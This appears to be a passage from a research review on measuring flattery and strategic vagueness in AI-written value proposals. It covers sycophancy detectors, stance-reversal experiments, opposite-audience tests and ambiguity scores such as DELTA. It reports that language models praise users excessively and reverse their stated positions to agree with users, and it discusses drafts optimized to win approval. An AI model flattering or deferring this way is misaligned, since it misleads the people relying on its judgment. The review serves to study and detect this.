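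W = α / (1 + e^−(b + cΔ))

excess praise = P − W, or zero if W is larger

Δ is the quality of the contribution minus the expected quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted α, b and c to human judgments, separately for each target of praise. With the invented values α = 2, b = −2 and c = 4, a contribution that just meets expectations (Δ = 0) warrants 0.24 units of praise, and one that exceeds them by half the scale (Δ = 0.5) warrants 1 unit. A response with 1 unit of praise is 0.76 units too flattering in the first case and not excessive in the second.

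On responses held back for testing, this score had an AUROC of 0.919 against the researchers' labels, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.4 judging the whole conversation. The researchers also recruited two experienced schoolteachers to label responses, giving them only a definition of praise. Against the teachers' labels, the score had an AUROC of 0.843 and the GPT-5.4 judge had 0.699.

Readers of a public proposal have usually contributed nothing, so the amount of praise they warrant hardly varies between drafts, and the method reduces to adding up the praise. That sum still beat the judge, scoring 0.851 against the researchers' labels and 0.758 against the teachers'. For a value proposal, asking a model to find and grade each compliment therefore seems better than asking it whether the text is sycophantic.

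Rates of excessive praise vary widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses to moral reasoning but 0.3% of responses on chemistry. GPT-5.4's rate on moral reasoning was 53.9%. Proposals about values may therefore contain flattery even if nobody optimized them for approval. However, these responses went to a person who had just offered an argument, which is a more natural occasion for a compliment than a proposal is.

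Most of the excess praise was for the user's answer, not for the user, so a search for phrases like "you are brilliant" would miss it. In a collective process, the equivalent would be praise for what the group produced, such as "This principle captures the rare wisdom of your discussion." Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%, so control drafts need a prompt that invites feedback to the same degree.

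### Looking for hidden deference in a single text

Agreement is harder to detect, because a text that defers to its reader may look like any other argument. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector could recognize it. They first asked 17 language models, 30 times per question and in neutral terms, whether various everyday habits and decisions were good or bad. If at least 80% of a model's answers to a question agreed, they treated the majority answer as the model's firm stance.

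The researchers then opened a new conversation in which the user stated the opposite preference, without giving any argument, and asked the same question 30 more times. They labelled an answer as a reversal if it contradicted the model's original stance, for example if a model that had consistently called cleaning up after pets good now called it bad. They labelled an answer that kept the original stance as firm. This produced 290,460 labelled responses on up to 600 topics. Reversal rates ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral 7B, and more capable models generally reversed less often.

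The models also had instructions not to address the user or mention the preference, so that each response would read like an answer to a neutral question. This suppressed open compliments, so the results concern hidden deference. A detector might do much better on open praise.

The detectors received only the response and were tested on topics that were not in their training data. The best one, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large classifier, had an average AUROC of 0.701, ranging from 0.597 on Gemini's responses to 0.881 on the Mistral models' responses. Two general-purpose models that judged the responses without fine-tuning averaged 0.590 and 0.536, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both were small, with seven and eight billion parameters, so a stronger judge might do better. Every detector performed close to chance on responses from one recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

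Performance fell on unfamiliar models. In a separate test, a smaller classifier averaged 66.7% on the model family it had trained on and 59.5% on other families. Training on several families at once raised the AUROC to 87.3% on a family left out of the training, and to 79.5% on GPT models when the training used only open models. A detector for value proposals would therefore need examples from many drafting models, probably including the one suspected of writing the proposal.

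Even these figures may overstate how well detection would work on value proposals. A text that calls cleaning up after pets bad is probably a reversal, whoever wrote it, so a detector could score well partly by learning which verdicts are unusual. But proposals often concern values on which reasonable people differ, where an unusual verdict is a much weaker clue.

Sorting sycophantic texts into types is also difficult. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed a Gemma 2 model to respond to 948 socially awkward situations with one of three motives: warmth, winning approval, or avoiding conflict. The model's internal activations separated the three perfectly. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the texts and chose from five labels, was right 57.8% of the time. It recognized 72% of the approval-seeking responses, which contained noticeable flattery, but only 18.7% of the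 conflict-avoiding ones, about as many as random guessing would.

Reading a model's activations could help detect flattery, but someone judging a finished proposal rarely has access to them. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used activations to measure degrees of sycophancy. In the study, a model rewrote its answers in steps to be more or less sycophantic. Politeness, hedging and sentiment changed only modestly between the steps, while a judge's sycophancy scores rose steeply, so counting polite or positive words is likely to miss much of the difference in sycophancy.

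### Writing for opposite audiences

Anyone who can run the drafting system can better detect flattery by adapting the design of Jiang and colleagues to compare drafts. The tester gives the system one set of facts, asks for proposals on the same question for two audiences with opposite stated views, and checks whether the recommended values flip.

Detecting flattery requires testing a model with users on both sides of a question, because agreement with one side may only reflect the model's own preference. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that a Llama model agreed 90% of the time with users who said that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse, so it had a stable preference for books. On cats and dogs, however, it tended to agree with whichever side the user took.

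On painful truths, the tester could tell the system that one audience puts candour first and the other puts gentleness first. Neither description should include an argument, because it is reasonable to change a recommendation in response to a good argument. A third set of drafts, with no audience specified, shows what the system recommends on its own. People who don't know which audience each draft was for then record whether the draft recommends candour or gentleness. The invented results below are for two systems and 50 drafts per audience, and every draft recommends one of the two values.

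| System | Candour recommended to the candour audience | Candour recommended to the gentleness audience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 46 of 50 (92%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 6 points |
| Follower | 46 of 50 (92%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 62 points |

The systems would look the same if tested only on the candour audience. The drafts for the gentleness audience show that Follower usually recommends what its readers already prefer. With 50 drafts per audience, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points for Steady's gap and 15 for Follower's, so only Steady's gap could easily be due to chance.

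Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, use a ratio instead of a gap, which requires neither a correct answer nor a model as judge:

S = log₁₀(share choosing an answer when nudged towards it / share choosing it when nudged away)

For candour, Follower scores log₁₀(0.92 / 0.30), or 0.49. It recommends gentleness to 70% of one audience and 8% of the other, which gives a score of 0.94. The same drafts produce different scores depending on which value is the reference, but the gap between audiences is 62 points either way. The gap is therefore safer to report for a proposal with two options.

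Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral conflicts, contested debate questions and comparisons of two answers. Scores were mostly positive and tended to rise when the user sounded more certain, so the two audience descriptions should state their views with equal certainty. On the debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes moved away from the user's view, which would appear as a negative gap. Telling models not to be sycophantic didn't work reliably and made some more sycophantic, so a developer's assurance that the prompt prohibited flattery is weak evidence that the drafts contain none.

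### When the recommendation should follow the audience

A large gap isn't always a fault. If a town asks for a statement of its residents' principles, the text should depend on what those residents value, so Follower may be doing exactly what its users requested. But if the task is to argue for the best rule on painful truths, being told only that the readers prefer gentleness gives little reason to reverse the conclusion.

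This also complicates the results of Jiang and colleagues. Reversals were more common on personal subjects, such as relationships and work (32% each), than on health (13%) or the environment (7%). They suggest that models yield more readily where people are entitled to their own preferences. What is good for someone can depend on what they want, so some of these reversals may have been sensible advice.

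Many value proposals fall between these cases because they draw on people's opinions and also claim to give good reasons. A draft can make the difference clear by stating what it is based on. "Because this group puts candour first, the system should answer directly" shows that the recommendation depends on the audience. "Any thoughtful person will see that the system must answer directly" leaves that dependence unstated, and it looks especially bad next to a draft claiming that any thoughtful person will see that the system must gently deflect.

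The facts should stay the same whatever the task. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes that confirming a correct claim is helpful, not sycophantic, so a measure must account for whether the claim is true. If the draft for the candour audience says that most patients want a full prognosis and the draft for the gentleness audience says that most don't, at least one is false, even if each group's values were a legitimate input. The drafts should also be checked for omissions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) recommends that models in political discussions recognize a user's views but also introduce alternatives where appropriate. By that standard, each draft should include the main objection to its audience's preference.

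However, the test misses flattery given equally to both audiences. A system that calls both wise and recommends candour to both has a gap of zero, so the tester should still count the compliments.

### When nearly every text contains the marker

Compliments in a proposal may be weak evidence of persuasion optimization if the drafting model always produces them. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in Britain. Most of them spoke aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. The model had either no assigned position or instructions to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough. A control group recorded their views without talking to a model.

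A language model then searched the transcripts for validation, which the study defined as enthusiastic agreement that praises the user's insight. It found validation in 94% to 99% of conversations, depending on the condition. It also classified a whole conversation as sycophantic if the model talking to the user reinforced the user's opinion without really challenging it. This was true of 98% of conversations without an assigned position and 87% of those in each of the other two conditions.

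On an 11-point scale, conversations with the model that argued "not far enough" moved people's opinions 0.96 points towards that view relative to the control group, and conversations with the model that argued "too far" moved them 0.38 points the other way. Even the model without a position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". People in sycophantic conversations changed their opinions no more than the rest, but they felt that the model was more aligned with them, enjoyed the conversation more and found the model more persuasive.

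This is weaker evidence against an effect of flattery than it sounds. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, which leaves few to compare with the rest. The estimated effect was close to zero, but its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.4 points, which doesn't rule out an effect as large as the shift towards "too far". The study also didn't assign how much the model flattered in each conversation, and it covered only one topic.

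A marker that appears in nearly every draft, like the word "dignity", can't distinguish the optimized ones. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a text was optimized than if it was not. Suppose 99% of optimized drafts and 94% of control drafts contain validation. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.94, or 1.05, so finding validation barely changes the odds that a draft was optimized. Not finding it would be evidence against optimization, with a ratio of 0.01 / 0.06, or 0.17, but that would seldom happen. The amount of praise may still differ between the two groups, which is another reason to add up the strength of the compliments.

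Control drafts from an ordinary chatbot may already flatter, because its developers may have trained it for approval too. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Instructions to put accuracy first lowered this rate to 54.8%, and instructions to be strongly sycophantic raised it to 89.5%. A second set of control drafts, written with accuracy-first instructions, would help show how much flattery comes from the model's default style.

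In Naveed and Fain's study of 200 people discussing policy questions, participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the default. The explicitly sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default, and no version changed people's opinions significantly more often than another. Flattery might still win votes for a value proposal without changing beliefs, but these results suggest that adding more flattery to an already agreeable draft gains little.

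### What readers perceive

Most of these measurements don't cover whether readers feel flattered. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed common ways of measuring sycophancy, such as giving the model a user's biography or asking it "Are you sure?". None of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour. Because "sycophancy" implies an attempt to gain human approval, they recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that don't measure those perceptions. They also warn that tests with biographies can confuse sycophancy with personalization. The same problem arises when an audience's values are a legitimate input to a proposal.

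The criticism applies to both the reversals that Jiang and colleagues counted and the opposite-audiences test. Either method can show, without asking any reader, that a recommendation depends on the audience. But it is reasonable to test a claim that a text flatters people by asking those people.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) presents a questionnaire for detecting flattery, developed with 877 participants who read conversations between a chatbot and another person. Its eight items form three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers gave higher scores to chatbots instructed to flatter the user than to chatbots instructed to challenge the user. Higher excitement scores were associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot, and higher obsequiousness scores with unfavourable ones, so a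 single question about whether a draft is "too positive" would mix features that readers like with features they dislike.

Some items, such as whether the chatbot "showed excessive flattery", would suit a value proposal with little change, but those about agreement assume that the reader has stated a view. The participants were also onlookers, and a compliment may seem more reasonable to the person who receives it. A test of a proposal should therefore ask members of its intended audience to rate optimized and control drafts without knowing which is which. Their ratings can't replace the opposite-audiences test, because readers who see one version can't tell that another group received the opposite advice.

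## Measuring vagueness that lets readers supply their own meaning

If a system writes a different draft for each of two opposed audiences, telling each what it wants to hear, a tester can compare the drafts. But one vague draft can please both audiences, so this comparison can miss it. For example, the invented draft QUIET reads "AI systems might balance honesty with kindness, with attention to context." Someone who wants chatbots to tell dying patients the truth can read it as a call for honesty, and someone who wants chatbots to comfort those patients can read it as a call for kindness. If both vote for the proposal, they have approved opposite rules.

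Interpretive ambiguity is how far readers disagree about what a text permits or forbids in concrete cases. It can be high even when the wording doesn't sound vague. For example, readers of the rule "An AI system must never deceive a user" may disagree about whether a chatbot deceives a patient by changing the subject.

### Statements that seem personal to everyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, the psychologist Bertram Forer (1949) showed how readily people accept a general statement as a truth about themselves. Thirty-nine students in an introductory psychology class took a personality test, and a week later each received a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and a claim that the reader is sociable at some times and reserved at others.

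When asked how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, 34 of the 39 students rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a research review, reports an average rating of 4.3. The students accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements. All but one accepted the statement about self-criticism, but only 12 students accepted the statement that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

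Forer argued that people recognize a common trait in themselves without noticing that everyone else has it too. When a personality sketch consists of such traits, their agreement with it is no evidence that the test works, because anyone would have agreed. Researchers can check a value proposal for the same problem by testing whether people with opposite views all find their own view in it.

The students judged single statements more carefully than the whole. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test that had supposedly produced it a 4. Across the class, ratings of the test were not significantly related to the number of statements accepted. Asking readers about each sentence of a proposal should therefore reveal more than asking whether they endorse all of it.

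The experiment differs from a vote on values in three ways. The sketch described its readers, whereas a proposal recommends something to them. Some of the statements were compliments, including one about being an independent thinker, so flattery may have contributed to the result. The students also believed that the sketch was based on their own answers. The closest parallel is the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements from participants' opinions. Participants may therefore expect to find their own view in the result, and a vague statement lets them find it.

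### Voters and ambiguous candidates

Political scientists have asked whether election candidates gain votes by being vague. *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972) models an ambiguous position as a lottery over the policies the candidate might adopt. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one reader values a rule of full frankness at 10, a compromise at 3 and a rule of full gentleness at 0, while another values frankness at 0, the compromise at 3 and gentleness at 10. If both think a vague proposal is equally likely to end up as frankness or gentleness, it is worth 5 to each of them, and both prefer it to the compromise. If the compromise were worth 7 to each, both would choose it instead. In this model, vagueness appeals to people who prefer a gamble on getting everything they want to a certain compromise.

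Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, objected that the lottery theory makes weak predictions and can explain only some kinds of ambiguity. The rival explanation is that politicians say little about specific policies so that voters will focus on things everybody favours, such as peace, prosperity and honest government. A proposal full of words like "dignity" and "compassion" could work the same way.

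Later experiments varied how precisely a candidate stated a position. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, found that ambiguity did not repel voters on average and might even attract them. When candidates had no party label, ambiguity appealed to people who didn't mind risk and to people unsure of their own preferences. With party labels, voters responded even more favourably, because they assumed that a vague candidate from their own party held positions close to theirs. Most value proposals have no party label, so the result without labels is probably the better guide.

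A voter who gambles on a candidate knows that the candidate's position is open, while a voter who makes an optimistic guess may not realize they are guessing. Only the second voter has misunderstood the candidate. For someone judging a value proposal, whether people misunderstand it matters more than how many support it.

Other studies found little or no benefit. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, a survey experiment on the 2020 American presidential election, found that ambiguity about healthcare gave Kamala Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination, and hurt her against one of them, Elizabeth Warren, among some participants. Tiemann's *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty* (2025) found that blurred positions with known odds, which are close to the lottery in Shepsle's model, neither attracted nor repelled voters.

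In *Choice vs. Action*, Krupnikov and Ryan (2017) questioned whether people who choose an ambiguous candidate in an experiment would also act on that choice. Endorsing a value proposal online usually takes little effort, so a vague text might get many clicks but few committed supporters.

### The case for leaving things open

Vagueness also has defenders. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on how to handle a particular case. Judges, for example, can decide a case together without settling which moral theory is true. Sunstein also described people who agree on an abstraction, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about its applications. Such agreements help make it possible for people with deep differences to write a constitution.

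The first kind of agreement supports the invented draft PLAIN better than it supports QUIET. PLAIN says "An AI system should tell a user a painful truth when asked directly, even if the user will be distressed." One doctor might accept it out of respect for patients' choices and another because informed patients plan better, so they agree on what the chatbot will do without having to agree on why. People who accept QUIET can agree only on an abstraction, because it leaves the chatbot's behaviour open.

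Open wording also lets a rule adapt to situations its drafters did not foresee. *Causal Artificial Intelligence in Legal Language Processing* recounts the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars is uncertain. Hart regarded such doubtful cases as a drawback that comes with using general words. No value proposal can avoid them entirely, and a very specific rule written for today's chatbots may suit later systems badly.

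In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) accept that ambiguity can build consensus and allow adaptation, but argue that its value depends on the institutions that resolve it. Agencies turn broad laws into detailed regulations, precedents bind courts, and American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone. Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, has no comparable safeguards. The model picks one reading of a principle when it judges an answer, and training then reinforces that reading.

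Voters can be unsure what they are deciding even where courts exist. Dong and colleagues cite Quebec's 1995 sovereignty referendum, which failed by about one percentage point and whose question left it unclear what a yes vote would have required. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge in advance whether such a question is clear enough.

Open wording is therefore easiest to defend when voters know what it leaves undecided and who will decide it. A proposal can include both facts: "This principle does not settle whether a chatbot should volunteer painful truths. The hospital's ethics committee will decide that and publish its reasons." Voters can endorse this wording without believing that the question has already been settled in their favour.

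### Word lists, direct ratings and rubrics

The simplest measures look up words in a list. One published list gives about 40,000 English words and phrases a concreteness score from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), based on human ratings, and a program can average the scores of the words in a text. But concrete words don't guarantee a clear rule. "A hand to hold, a lamp in the window: that is how AI should speak to the dying" uses concrete nouns but leaves unclear whether the chatbot should answer the question.

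VAGO, a tool by Benjamin Icard, Paul Égré and colleagues, uses a list of vague expressions sorted into types that include approximation ("about"), generality ("some"), words of degree ("tall") and words that combine several criteria without fixed weights ("good"). Sorting them is more informative than a single concreteness score because it separates imprecise quantities from words that depend on the speaker's standards. But such a list could count "painful" in PLAIN, where it does little harm, and still miss that "balance" in QUIET leaves the whole decision open.

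A language model can instead rate the ambiguity of a text directly. Dong and colleagues had three models rate texts from 1 to 7 under two sets of instructions. The first set defined ambiguity in the ordinary sense, with features such as hedging and lack of detail. The second asked the models to imagine concrete situations and judge how much people with different values would disagree about how to apply the text in them.

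A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe one for policy statements that people write to attract broad support. Its specificity scale has four levels:

| Score | Meaning | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An aspiration with which anyone could agree | "Hiring should be fair to everyone" |
| 1 | A direction without details | "Minimum wage should be raised" |
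| 2 | At least one number, threshold or condition | "Raise the minimum wage to $15" |
| 3 | Several linked details, such as who pays or when it starts | A rise to $18, with a tax to fund it and help for small businesses |

The rubric combines specificity with three other scores:

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

V is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for nonsense, S is specificity, J is justification from 0 to 2, and P is 1 if the statement acknowledges competing concerns and 0 if not. PLAIN states a condition ("when asked directly"), gives no reason, and acknowledges the user's distress, so it scores (2/3 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.56. QUIET has no policy content and gives no reason, so its whole score of 0.33 comes from mentioning two competing values without resolving the conflict between them. It is therefore safer to report specificity on its own.

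Claude Opus 4.6's ratings on the specificity scale closely matched those of two human coders, with a kappa of 0.90. The test covered only 12 statements, which the coders had also used to refine the rubric, so agreement on new texts may be lower.

Specificity is easy to score, but the score measures how much detail a text gives, not whether readers agree about its meaning. Dong and colleagues cite one encouraging result for rubrics from prediction markets, where people bet on future events under written contracts. Scores on a clarity rubric predicted which contracts would end in dispute, with an AUROC of about 0.75. That rubric was designed for such contracts, so someone would have to write and test a new one for value proposals.

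### Measuring disagreement over cases

Dong and colleagues measure interpretive ambiguity more directly, by asking people or simulated people what a text implies. They call this measure DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity).

The method starts with several texts on the same question and a set of cases they might apply to. The cases should be realistic and hard enough to cause disagreement. In the automated version, GPT-5 receives two texts at a time and invents situations that comply with one and violate the other. This focuses the cases on details where the texts differ.

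The next step is to find raters with varied interests. The automated version has GPT-5 invent stakeholders in opposing pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and describe each in five sentences. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answers as each of them. The researchers chose a model that doesn't reason before answering because reasoning tends to make the answers more alike.

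Each rater answers two questions about each text and case: does the text permit this, and does the text prohibit it? The answers should be opposites, but often they aren't. A policy might say that students can't use AI for their homework, for instance, while the case concerns a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The policy doesn't prohibit that, but doesn't clearly permit it either. For each rater, let q be 1 if the answer to the first question is yes and 0 if not, and let q′ be the same for the second question. The rater's judgment is

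x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2

This gives a score of 1 if the rater thinks the text permits the case, 0 if the rater thinks it prohibits the case, and 0.5 if the two answers conflict or the text doesn't seem to address the case.

Let x̄ be the average judgment of all raters. The disagreement on that case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

If x̄ is the chance that a random verdict is "permitted", two independent verdicts conflict with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄). This probability is at most one half, so the formula doubles it to give a scale from 0 to 1. A case scores 0 when all verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly.

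The score has two parts. The variance of the judgments, s², is the average of x² minus x̄². Substituting this into the formula gives

d = 4 × average of x(1 − x) + 4s²

The first part comes from uncertainty within raters, because x(1 − x) is zero unless a rater's judgment is 0.5. The second comes from differences between raters. If every rater is undecided, d is 1 even though nobody disagrees. The DELTA score of a text is the average of d over all cases.

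### PLAIN and QUIET with ten raters

Suppose ten people apply PLAIN and QUIET to three invented cases:

- **Deflection:** A patient with a terminal illness asks a chatbot whether it is terminal. The chatbot replies only that every patient is different.
- **Rejection:** A novelist asks whether a manuscript is ready for publishers. The chatbot says that it isn't and explains why.
- **Unasked truth:** A widower talks about his late wife. The chatbot mentions, unprompted, that an earlier scan might have saved her.

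The table shows how many raters give each judgment. All the counts are invented.

| Case | Draft | Permitted (1) | Undecided (0.5) | Prohibited (0) | x̄ | Within raters | Between raters | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | PLAIN | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Deflection | QUIET | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Rejection | PLAIN | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
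| Rejection | QUIET | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unasked truth | PLAIN | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Unasked truth | QUIET | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The average judgment for QUIET and the deflected patient is (5 + 0.5) / 10, or 0.55, so d is 4 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.99. The one undecided rater contributes 4 × 0.25 / 10, or 0.10, and the other 0.89 comes from raters who reached different verdicts.

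Averaged over the three cases, PLAIN scores 0.40 and QUIET 0.82. More than half of PLAIN's score (0.23) comes from uncertainty within raters, because PLAIN covers only direct questions and most raters notice that it doesn't address the widower. Most of QUIET's score (0.66) comes from differences between raters who each think they know what it means. The between-rater part is therefore the better sign that readers are supplying their own meaning, and is worth reporting separately. It is imperfect because a rater who guesses consistently on both questions will look confident.

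The scores depend heavily on the choice of cases. Without the widower case, PLAIN would score about 0.10 and QUIET 0.92. If every case involved an unasked truth, PLAIN would look more ambiguous than QUIET. DELTA scores are therefore comparable only between texts that the same raters have applied to the same cases, so control drafts have to be scored in the same run as the suspect draft.

The method can also improve a draft. Adding "It should not volunteer painful truths" to PLAIN would settle the widower's case. A sentence that openly leaves that case to an ethics committee would earn no credit under DELTA, because raters would still be undecided. A person therefore has to check whether a proposal admits its gaps.

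### How well the scores match people's judgments

Dong and colleagues compared the automated scores with human scores on 20 university speech policies. The policies, which they wrote themselves, ranged from a ban on threats of violence against specific people to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The 20 cases came from real campus controversies. Thirty people, divided equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy.

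The automated and human scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.48, where 1 means two rankings have the same order and 0 means they have no relationship, so the automated version was moderately good at ranking the policies. The other methods did worse. Average concreteness had little relationship with the human scores, and direct ratings of ambiguity had a weak one. Asking a model to imagine possible disagreements also worked poorly, even though the instructions described the idea behind DELTA. It seems to matter that the raters judge actual cases one at a time.

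The simulated raters also had a slightly different task from the human participants, who had to apply each policy like a referee and set aside their own opinions of the policy and the speech. The simulated raters were told to answer from their own point of view, so some of their disagreement may reflect what they wanted the policy to say. That could help detect wishful reading, but it makes the score harder to interpret.

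Another test used 20 statements about Australia's head of state, constructed for the test and based on the country's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but were designed so that two opposing groups of simulated raters would apply them in the same way. The other ten sounded precise but relied on terms that the groups understood differently. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous. Language models that rated the statements directly put them in nearly the reverse order, under both sets of instructions.

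This shows that a model's impression of vagueness can be badly wrong, but not how often that happens with ordinary texts. The researchers designed the statements, cases and raters to expose this weakness, so DELTA was almost guaranteed to succeed. They acknowledge that someone could probably write texts that mislead DELTA too.

A full run with 60 cases, 30 raters and two questions takes 3,600 short answers per text, but smaller runs are often enough. On the speech policies, ten cases and ten raters gave a ranking that correlated at 0.87 with the ranking from the full set. This shows only that a smaller sample of the same simulated raters gives similar results, not that the results are right. For a single important proposal, recruiting 30 people to judge ten or twenty cases would be a better use of money.

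### Ambiguity in rules for AI systems

He and colleagues applied a similar idea to rules like those a value proposal might contain. They rephrased 56 principles from a published constitution for Anthropic's Claude as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open language models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

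The researchers measured disagreement with entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. Entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The DELTA formula gives 0.64 and 0.96 for the same splits, so the choice of formula matters much less than the choice of judges and cases.

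For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Two rules, one on equal treatment and one requiring the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", caused disagreement in over 85% of conversations. These rules came from a leading developer, so a high ambiguity score is not in itself evidence that someone wrote a proposal to win votes.

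Instructions on how to interpret a rule can reduce disagreement among judges without changing the rule. The researchers wrote twelve such instructions based on legal practice, including one to read the rule narrowly and one to read it broadly. On the five most disputed rules, judges given no instruction disagreed the most or nearly the most. The instructions helped more with some rules than others, and few of them helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. A value proposal could include similar instructions.

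The team also had a language model rewrite five ambiguous rules. This time the judge was a single model that applied each of the twelve instructions in turn.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
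| Respect freedom of thought, religion and expression | Not contain anything that violates them | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions may have achieved their apparently large improvement by requiring less. A chatbot that gives someone a recipe isn't opposing torture, so judges could disagree about whether it follows the original rule to oppose it. They can all agree that it follows the revised rule, which only forbids condoning torture. The last two revisions don't seem much more precise than the originals, and consistent judgments from a single model are weak evidence that people would agree. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions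 with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning.

In *At the boundary*, a PNAS editorial introducing this research and related work, Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) ask how to refine rules without settling for mere consistency. A drafter could lower an ambiguity score by making a principle so weak that almost nothing violates it. Anyone using such a score should therefore also check how many of the cases the proposal prohibits.

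### Whether ambiguity wins support

Dong and colleagues did not find that ambiguous statements attract support from opposing groups. They had expected such support, which should appear if readers approve of whatever meaning they supply.

They first examined four public discussions on Pol.is, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. One discussion was about regulating Uber in Taiwan, and three were about climate policy in Austria. Pol.is groups participants who vote similarly, and each of these discussions had two groups. The researchers measured a statement's cross-group support as the lower of its approval rates in the two groups, so a statement with 80% approval in one group and 30% in the other scored 30%.

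More ambiguous statements did not reliably get more cross-group support in any of the four discussions. In the energy discussion they got somewhat less, with a rank correlation between −0.14 and −0.30 at the participation thresholds where it was statistically significant.

The team then analysed 612 statements from the Habermas Machine that had won their groups' rankings on eight political questions. They included only groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy. As ambiguity increased, fewer participants strongly agreed with the statement, and more were neutral or agreed slightly. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity seemed to weaken supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

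These results count against the idea that vagueness is an easy way to win votes, but other explanations are possible. Deep division within a group could lead both to a vaguer statement, because members have little common ground, and to weaker agreement with it. Leaving out the groups that began in agreement only partly solves this, because some divided groups are much further apart than others. Including only winning statements could also hide an effect, because it leaves out the statements that participants liked least.

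The ambiguity scores are also uncertain because they came from simulated raters, which the researchers had not compared with people in either of these settings. One rater for the British question on prisons simulated a Michigan homeowner who wanted savings credited to her property tax bill. The Pol.is statements were also machine translations from Chinese and German.

Noisy scores make real correlations look smaller. If the simulated scores match human ones about as loosely here as they did for campus speech, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as roughly 0.14. The four discussions had 63 to 133 usable statements each, which gives the correlations a margin of error of about 0.17 to 0.25. A moderate benefit of ambiguity could therefore have gone undetected, although a strong one would probably have appeared in at least one discussion.

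The Agora experiment suggests that people turn to vagueness when they write for a score. Ravi and colleagues asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic workers, aiming for the most support from 90 people the team had interviewed. GPT-4.1 predicted each interviewee's support from the transcript, and the students could revise their policies as often as they liked. Half of the study's design resembles training a drafting system on predicted approval, with students in place of the model.

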